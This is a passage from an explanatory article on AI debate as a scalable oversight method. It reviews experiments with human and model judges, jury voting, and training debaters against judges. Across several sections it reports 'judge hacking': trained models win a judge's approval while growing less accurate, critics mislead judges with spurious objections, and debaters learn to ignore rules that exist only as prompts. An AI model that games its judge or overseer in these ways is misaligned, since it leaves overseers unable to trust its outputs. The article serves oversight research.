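The two groups differed most when a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one. Mainstream judges gave up the right answer in about 61% of these sessions and sceptics in 39%. When the consultant was right and the judge wrong, judges in both groups switched to the right answer about three-quarters of the time. People who distrust official advice may also be warier of an AI adviser, though these figures come from 76 and 64 sessions, and each person judged several claims.

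Rahman and colleagues later added claims about climate change and reported that debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10% across the two subjects. The gap was ten points for COVID-19, so it was presumably closer to four for climate change.

### Judges who know little about the subject

Carro and colleagues chose subjects people would have only weak beliefs about. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States held back an existing market by banning these flights. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and then concluded the technology wasn't viable. A person who thinks nobody ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false statement.

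The researchers first asked people for that general belief, and kept the numbers with true and false beliefs roughly equal. Each person then chose between the two specific statements, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued every side, in three rounds of up to 100 words per turn. The researchers analysed responses from 507 people across five experiments. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them.

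Accuracy rose by 16 points with debate but fell from 51.25% to 48.75% with consultancy. The table, calculated from the published figures, divides these changes into right answers kept and wrong answers corrected. It includes the mainstream judges from the COVID-19 experiment for comparison.

| Judges | Format | Right at first | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
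| Unfamiliar science | Debate | 41% | 89% | 35% | 58% |
| Unfamiliar science | Consultancy | 51% | 56% | 41% | 49% |
| COVID-19, mainstream views | Debate | 64% | 87% | 43% | 71% |
| COVID-19, mainstream views | Consultancy | 63% | 64% | 42% | 56% |

In both experiments, debate corrected wrong answers about as often as consultancy did, but far fewer people abandoned right answers in debate. Rahman and colleagues found this difference at every level of starting confidence. For example, judges who began less than 40% sure switched from right answers to wrong ones 12% of the time in debate and 41% of the time in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues similarly report that where debate helped model judges, it mostly stopped them from accepting wrong answers.

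This makes sense because a consultant who is right can correct a mistaken judge without an opponent. When the consultant is wrong, though, a judge who has the right answer gets no help defending it. A designer whose main problem is mistaken judges should therefore not expect debate to correct more of them than a single honest consultant would.

### Is the difference between the groups real?

At the end of the experiment on unfamiliar science, 53 of the 92 debate judges were right, compared with 39 of the 80 consultancy judges. The gap is 8.9 points. If the formats were equally good, with an overall accuracy of 53.5%, the standard error of the gap would be

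√(0.535 × 0.465 × (1/92 + 1/80)) ≈ 0.076,

or 7.6 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 8.9 points about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate, and detecting a true gap of this size reliably would take about 500 judges per format.

The evidence of improvement within the debate group is much stronger. Nineteen people moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and four moved the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. Carro and colleagues report p = 0.028 after correcting for the other tests they ran.

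However, the debate judges began ten points behind the consultancy judges and below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of their gain may be a recovery from an unlucky start. A fairer comparison applies each format's *k* and *c* to an imaginary group in which half the judges start out right. Debate would then finish at 62% and consultancy at 49%. This gap of about 14 points is barely significant (p ≈ 0.05) and would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests. The experiment gives good evidence that people improved after reading debates, but weaker evidence that debate was better than consultancy.

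Another 89 judges answered a different question on the same topic after the debate, to test whether judges had learned about the subject or only picked the better debater. For example, someone who had read about American policy might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The 89 judges scored 58.4%, almost the same as judges who answered the debated question. That is consistent with real learning, but it isn't significantly better than guessing.

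### Using confidence to choose which verdicts to trust

Designers can use the confidence judges state after a debate to decide which verdicts need another look. Carro and colleagues pooled the debate judges with people who had read a debate before a group discussion. Of the verdicts given straight after the debate, 61.3% were right. Among those given with at least 75% confidence, 74.0% were right. Raising the threshold to 85% increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the verdicts. A designer could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to more judges, but about a quarter of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

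How well judges' confidence reflects their accuracy depends on the format. Consultancy increased judges' average confidence from 57% to 73%, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate increased average confidence from 58% to 68%, and accuracy also rose. A confidence threshold that works for one format may therefore fail for another, so designers should set it using questions with known answers.

It might also help to choose judges by how confident they are before the debate. People who began less sure gained about four points more from debate than those who began more sure, but the difference could be due to chance. Until a larger test confirms the difference, there is little reason to recruit only undecided people.

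### What voting adds

To study voting, Carro and colleagues sorted existing verdicts into 72 groups, each containing the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate. A majority vote gave the right answer in 62.5% of the groups. Weighting each vote in proportion to the judge's stated confidence raised this to 65.3%. Under this weighting, one judge with 90% confidence outvotes two who chose the other answer with 40% confidence each.

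They describe these as gains of nearly 20 points over votes by the same groups before the debate, which would have been right 43.1% and 45.8% of the time. But most of that gain came from reading the debate. Of the 324 people in the three experiments that supplied the verdicts, 58.6% were individually right after the debate, so majority voting added about four points. Weighting the votes then raised the number of correct groups from 45 to 47, too small a difference to show that weighting is better than an ordinary vote.

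Four points is what theory predicts for votes cast independently. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*p*² × (3 − 2*p*).

With *p* = 0.586, the formula gives 62.8%, almost exactly the observed figure, though 72 groups are too few to confirm it. Seven independent judges would be right about 68% of the time. Whether a gain of nine or ten points over a single judge is worth seven people's time depends on how serious a mistake would be.

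The same formula implies that if *p* is below one half, the majority is wrong more often than a single judge. People who began with a false general belief were right about 44% of the time after the debate. Groups in which they were the majority voted for the right answer only 41.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for groups in which most people began with a true belief. Adding judges therefore can't fix a format that leaves the average judge worse than chance, so it is safer to check that single judges beat chance on a type of question before paying for more of them.

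### Why discussion may add nothing

Judges could also talk before voting. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then met in small online chat rooms. A coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute and ended the discussion after three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it, while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

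Another 105 people each discussed a debate with two language models, which argued for opposite answers. The participants didn't know who or what they were talking to. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance. They again became more confident.

Earlier research had suggested that discussion would help more. Carro and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues in which even one-minute discussions in small groups improved combined judgments. Discussion may have helped less here because the judges had all just read the same three rounds of argument on both sides and had little new to tell each other. It might be more useful if each judge had seen different evidence, but this experiment didn't test that.

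Discussion can also destroy information. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and vote independently. When all three agree, they are right 77% of the time, and when they split two to one, the majority is right 60% of the time. The designer can therefore use the size of the majority to decide how far to trust the verdict. If the third judge gives in to the other two during a discussion, the verdict stays the same, but the designer can no longer see that it is less reliable. Designers who want a discussion should record each person's vote first, so they can measure whether discussion makes the verdicts more accurate.

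Judges in the minority are more likely to give in when a panel must agree. Carro and colleagues tested this with panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each instructed to hold a general belief that was either true or false. Without a requirement to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed their answers 54% of the time and majority judges 5%. The panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Voting without discussion did significantly better, at 53.8%.

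The fall in accuracy may partly reflect the scoring, because the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels deadlocked, and the net loss was 19 correct verdicts. If most of the deadlocked panels started with a correct majority, they would account for most of the loss. Deadlock would then have done more harm than persuasion, though either would be a problem for a format that needs a verdict.

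Panels of seven judges did better when they combined several different models and demographic personas. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of Claude, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Because the models and personas were varied together, it's unclear which of them helped. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

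### Errors that judges share

The formula for voting assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that each judge is right 90% of the time on half the questions, but only 30% of the time on the other half, which contain a misleading intuition. Average accuracy is still 60%. A majority of three is right 97% of the time on the first half and 22% on the second, for an average of 59%. Three judges are therefore slightly worse than one, and adding more pushes accuracy towards 50%, because a large jury almost always gets the misleading questions wrong.

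Liu and colleagues found that the rhetorical devices they tested moved verdicts towards whichever side used them, which is evidence that people err in the same direction. A jury of similar people could therefore all fall for the same device.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) apply this concern to debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. A recursive debate narrows a dispute to smaller and smaller claims. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic errors could allow a dishonest debater to win, and argue that a diverse jury could reduce the danger. They also argue that judges should be assessed on the worst claims that a debater can steer them towards, rather than on their average accuracy.

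As a rough illustration, suppose a judge is wrong about 5% of small claims and a debater can steer the dispute to any of 20. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them is 64%. A dishonest debater who knows which one will win most of these debates. Three judges who make the same mistakes are no better than one. But if their errors are independent, a majority is wrong about only 0.7% of claims, and the chance that it is wrong about at least one of the 20 falls to about 14%.

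The argument therefore depends on judges having different weaknesses, which differences in age or nationality don't guarantee. A designer can check whether their weaknesses differ by testing the judges on questions with known answers. If two judges are wrong about the same claims far more often than expected by chance, they share weaknesses, and replacing one of them would help more than adding a third person like them.

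The voting results don't yet show that juries solve the problem. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed statements to defend, so the debaters couldn't search for claims that people misjudge. For this reason, the researchers say their results concern average performance. In the model panels, majority voting preserved errors that most members shared, as Voudouris and colleagues predict.

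### When a model can stand in for a person

Human juries are expensive, while model judges can read thousands of debates in a day. Whether model judges can replace people in tests of a debate format depends partly on what the models already know. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human and model judges couldn't see the stories being debated and knew little about them beforehand. Both judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy.

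The results were different in the experiments on unfamiliar science. People started near 50%, but the five commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested already gave the right answer between 84% and 93% of the time. Debate significantly helped only one of them, GPT-5.2, which improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. Testing a format on a model that already gets most answers right can't show how the format would affect someone who doesn't know the answers.

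Carro and colleagues tried to make the models more like people by telling half of them to hold a false general belief. The share of these judges with the right answer changed as follows.

| Judges with a false general belief | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
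| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

Even whether debate helped depended on the model, so a designer could reach the opposite conclusion by choosing a different one. This may be partly because the instructions told each model to answer from its assigned perspective but to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong reasons, and models may have balanced the two differently. The results may reflect how the models followed the prompt more than how much the debate persuaded them.

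Rahman and colleagues had more success giving model judges personas based on human judges. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without personas. This might make them useful as supervisors, but they were eight points too accurate to substitute for people in an experiment. The models without personas matched the human average almost exactly, but they may not have made the same mistakes.

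Small models can also favor the argument they read first, which can distort a comparison between debate formats. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B chose the right answer in 68% of debates when the argument for it came first and in 27% when it came second. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83% and 42%. If two formats differed in who speaks first, a comparison using such a judge would mostly measure its preference for the first speaker. Showing every debate in both orders reveals this bias, but a judge that depends so heavily on order isn't responding much to the arguments.

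A model's confidence also cannot replace a person's. People were more often right when they were confident. Claude judges instructed to hold a false belief were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, because their confidence followed that belief. A confidence threshold chosen with these judges would keep the wrong verdicts.

A model judge is most likely to be a reasonable substitute for people when the answer depends on a source the model has never seen and its verdicts don't change with the order of the arguments. Even then, a designer should first give people and the model the same debates in two formats, and compare *k* and *c* as well as final accuracy. If both sets of results favour the same format for the same reason, the model can help screen small variations, such as different word limits. Larger changes need a new comparison with people, as do tests of prior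 beliefs, confidence and discussion, where the two kinds of judge have already behaved differently.

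## Testing the format against debaters trained to win

A format that people judge well may still fail once its debaters have trained against the judge. In most of the experiments so far, language models defended an answer assigned in a prompt and could not learn from the verdicts. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI, and training rewards whatever wins, which may be better evidence or an argument that exploits a weakness in the judge.

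### How training finds a judge's weaknesses

Suppose one in 100 arguments for a wrong answer would fool the judge. A prompted debater that writes one argument succeeds 1% of the time, so the judge looks reliable. With *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% for 16 attempts and 95% for 300. A debater in training makes thousands of attempts, and each success makes it more likely to write similar arguments.

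*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows that models trained without an opponent can learn to win a judge's approval while giving fewer correct answers. Wang trained two small language models on school mathematics problems, rewarding them when a judge model that could not see the correct answers accepted their solutions. With one judge, acceptance of the smaller model's solutions to new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of correct solutions fell from 33% to 25%. With a weaker judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 9%. With the strongest judge, accuracy stayed at 33%. When Wang instead rewarded the larger model for correct answers, its accuracy rose by about five points, so the problem there was the judge, not the training method.

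A way of persuading the judge on one question may also work on many others. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues cut their set of training problems to a fifth of its size. Models rewarded for correct answers then did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had practised, but the gap was smaller for models rewarded for convincing a judge. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

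Debate adds an opponent that can expose such mistakes. But training improves both sides, so the outcome depends on whether honest debaters gain more from it than liars do. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, but they had not trained those debaters on the judge's verdicts.

### A loop of training and measuring

A designer can test a format as follows:

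1. Fix the rules, including how a verdict becomes a reward. Reserve some questions with known answers for testing.
2. Measure judge accuracy with untrained debaters.
3. Train the debaters on the judge's verdicts alone, saving copies of them at regular intervals. The known answers must not affect the reward, because in real use there would be none.
4. Measure judge accuracy again with each saved copy, on the reserved questions.
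5. Read the debates that the judge got wrong, change one rule, and start again with untrained debaters.

If a debater wins increasingly often while the judge's accuracy falls, that is a warning sign. In the comparison without debate, a single adviser should train against the same judge for as long as the debaters do. Repeated revision can fit the rules to the reserved questions, so the last measurement should use questions that no earlier measurement used.

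Win rates alone can't show when to stop training, because if both sides improve equally, each keeps winning half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched saved copies of the debaters against slightly earlier and later opponents. In one of their training runs, one side stopped clearly improving after about 40% of the training and the other after about 25%. Training can also fail completely. When Guan and Hou trained small models on prover-estimator debate, neither side learned its role. A designer should therefore check that the debaters got better at winning before drawing conclusions about the rules.

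### Early training on hidden stories

Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt to train debaters, which did not significantly raise judge accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael had more success in 2024, as they report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used the hidden-passage task, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as debater and GPT-4-Turbo as judge. They first trained the judge on human verdicts from earlier experiments, because it otherwise agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time.

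The debater then debated itself. At each of its two turns it wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The researchers scored the speeches by the judge's confidence at the end of each branch and trained the debater to make the higher-scoring speech of each pair more likely. They trained consultants similarly, but without an opponent.

After training, the debater beat an earlier version of itself 82.5% of the time, and judge accuracy was four percentage points higher (p < 10⁻⁶). The consultant also became more convincing, but judge accuracy in consultancy showed no trend. Averaged over the saved copies, accuracy was 77% for debate, 75% for double consultancy and 68% for consultancy, so most of debate's advantage over consultancy came from letting the judge compare two cases.

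After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. To test whether these habits worked only on one judge, Arnesen and colleagues showed the arguments to a different model, GPT-4o. The two judges ranked the debaters almost identically (a correlation of 0.98) but agreed much less about the consultants (0.51), apparently because the consultants had learned what persuaded one particular judge.

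This is good evidence that an opponent can move training in a useful direction, but the test was mild because the debaters were small models, training kept them close to their starting behaviour, and a story contains quotable evidence that many real questions lack.

### Stronger debaters and mathematics problems

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported a harder test, in which nothing was hidden from the judge. They trained one model, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play two roles. The solver wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and the critic argued against it. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that stayed fixed during training, voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

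In the comparison without debate, the judge saw only the solution. A third version rewarded the solver for matching the correct answer, to estimate how well it could do with a perfect judge. The table gives the solver's highest accuracy on new problems.

| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
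| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap. Two points is a small gain, and the researchers consider it less important than what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, but adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak. This matters because a developer with no known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't tell when to stop training.

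The researchers also tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 when they always match and 0 when the judge accepts wrong solutions as often as right ones. The correlation fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

Some of that stability may come from slower training. To keep two-sided training from becoming unstable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Slower training would delay any decline, but it wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak, and a further test suggests that the debate itself helped. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts deteriorated fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and slowest when the solver could also reply.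 With the reply, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. Adding the reply didn't help the stronger judge.

This is some reason to keep replies in debates when human judges can't check an answer themselves, even though prompted debates have shown little benefit from them.

### Keeping the two sides balanced

These results depended on a limit on the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues explain in a blog post about the work that accuracy then collapsed. When the critic always wins, a correct solution earns the solver no more reward than a wrong one, so the solver gets no signal to learn from. The critic also has an advantage because it reads the solution before deciding how to attack it.

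Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse. Even so, Kenton and colleagues warn that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless the rules restrict the players. Hacking here means winning through the judge's errors instead of by being right. Within the limits, the critic found some real gaps in solutions, but it also relied on emphasis and trivial objections. With 150 words, it was more aggressive and occasionally dominated. However, a short limit may not leave a critic enough room to explain a subtle error.

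Other changes did not help. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than showing it one. Making the solver write short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered its peak accuracy. Allowing draws, or using a critic that did not train, did no better than having no critic. The last result conflicts with work by Gould and colleagues, cited by Kenton and colleagues, in which adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. Gould and colleagues selected the best of several outputs instead of training the model, which might explain the difference.

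This work also uses a less demanding measure of success than a designer of debates for people needs. Kenton and colleagues would discard the debate after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They accept that the critic may lie, provided the solver's answers improve. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections. A developer might accept that result, but someone who wants people to read debates and reach correct verdicts could not.

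### Rising pressure on an image judge

A 2026 experiment revisited the original digit game and varied the players' skill. The judge, a weak classifier, saw only four of an image's 36 cells. In consultancy, one player named what the image showed and chose all four cells. In debate, an opponent chose two of them to make that answer look wrong. Software made these choices without any training. It ranked every possible choice by how well it worked on the judge, then picked at random from the best *k*. Play ranged from random, when *k* included every choice, to perfect, when *k* was 1.

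As pressure rose from random to perfect play, consultants named the right answer less often on all six sets of images, with drops of 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. In debate, the change ranged from a drop of 4.0 points to a gain of 1.8. Debate held up better, but this is not a clear win because random play was already very good. A player that chooses cells at random names the answer that the judge finds most convincing on average over all possible views. This makes it an ensemble, which combines many weak judgments and needs no opponent.

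| Accuracy | Digits | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with one random view | 60.6% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| Ensemble over all random views | 93.5% | 79.4% | 49.1% |
| Consultancy, perfect play | 90.4% | 72.6% | 40.9% |
| Debate, perfect play | 95.3% | 79.6% | 47.8% |
| Classifier that sees the whole image | 99.2% | 90.5% | 70.9% |

Even at its best level of pressure, debate beat the ensemble by less than three points on every set. The opponent mainly prevented the first player from finding rare views that fool the judge, and did little to help the judge see more of the truth. When the judge instead trained on evidence the players had chosen, it became harder to fool, and debate no longer had a meaningful advantage over consultancy.

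The game uses cells instead of arguments, and a random part of a picture is far more informative than a random line of a book. Still, it suggests a baseline that debate experiments usually omit, which is to show several judges different random parts of the evidence and average their verdicts. If a designer can do this, debate should also have to produce more accurate verdicts than this baseline.

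### Rules that debaters learn to get around

A limit on tone, length or evidence removes some ways of winning, and training then favours the most successful of those that remain. A limit that works with prompted debaters may therefore fail with trained ones, or may lead them to mislead judges in another way.

Rules that exist only as instructions are the weakest. Kenton and colleagues told one version of their critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and told another to present the strongest case against every solution. Because both were trained with the same reward, they ended up behaving the same way. A solver told to give wrong answers also learned during training to ignore the prompt and solve the problems. Debaters would probably learn to ignore a request for calm or truthful statements too, if ignoring it won debates.

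The rule therefore has to affect the reward or block the move. A penalty may be too small. Suppose the reward runs from 0 to 1 and each word over the limit reduces it by 0.002. If 50 extra words win another 20% of the judge's votes, the debater gains 0.2, loses 0.1 and keeps breaking the rule. Software that cuts off the text at the limit avoids this.

Software can count words and match quotations exactly, but it can't measure calmness exactly. A designer would need a model to score tone, and the debater could learn to fool that model as well as the judge. A model that checks facts has the same weakness. To test such a model, a designer can have people rate samples of the debater's statements from before and after training. If the model still passes the statements but people object to more of them, the debater has learned to get past the model without following the rule.

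Exact rules also leave gaps. A word limit doesn't stop a debater from packing in claims, and a verified quotation can still mislead. It is worth measuring how often honest debaters lose because of each tightened rule. Rules that handicap liars also won't be enough if the judge doesn't respond to the truth. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to judge solutions reasonably well when they used correct answers to reward it for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict.

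### What a test with people would cost

All the judges in these training experiments were models, and no published test appears to have used people to judge debaters trained this way. Carro and colleagues used both human and model judges, but their debaters were only prompted. Their human and model judges responded so differently that the results of the training experiments may not carry over to people.

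Having people supply every reward would be expensive. The settings published by Arnesen and colleagues imply that training one small debater under one version of the rules takes about 20,000 verdicts. At ten minutes each, that is more than 3,300 hours of reading, or about $67,000 at $20 an hour. Training a consultant for comparison would roughly double the cost. For long tasks, where one attempt by an AI system may run to millions of tokens (word fragments), Kenton and colleagues call fast human verdicts "hopelessly impractical".

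Theory suggests that each judgment could be short. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) defines a debate's query complexity as the fewest bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to decide a yes-or-no question correctly, and proves that very few are enough even for complex problems. But the result applies to an idealised judge, and it doesn't reduce the number of debates that training needs.

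Designers can use less of people's time by training debaters against a model that imitates human judges, as Arnesen and colleagues did, and asking people to judge only the saved copies. A small human test can detect a large drop in accuracy, but it can't confirm a small gain. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting a drop from 80% to 60% takes about 80 independent judgments before training and 80 after, or 27 hours of reading. Confirming a rise from 75% to 79%, like the one in the 2024 experiment, would take about 1,700 judgments at each stage and nearly 600 hours.

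Passing the small test would be weak evidence of safety. The debaters would have searched for the model's weaknesses, and people may have other weaknesses that the search missed. A designer can reduce this gap by adding the new human verdicts to the model's training data and running the loop again. A varied panel of judges might be harder to exploit, but that needs to be tested against trained debaters too.

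Another option is to let human debaters practise against human judges. Michael and colleagues came closest to this. They settled their rules in pilot debates in late 2022, then collected sessions from February to August 2023, setting aside times each week when the debaters could work together. The researchers wanted both sides to play as well as they could, so they told everyone the correct answer after each debate and kept separate leaderboards for judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters. Even so, in seven months they collected only 250 sessions between people, including the consultancies, far fewer than the thousands that a model can practise on.
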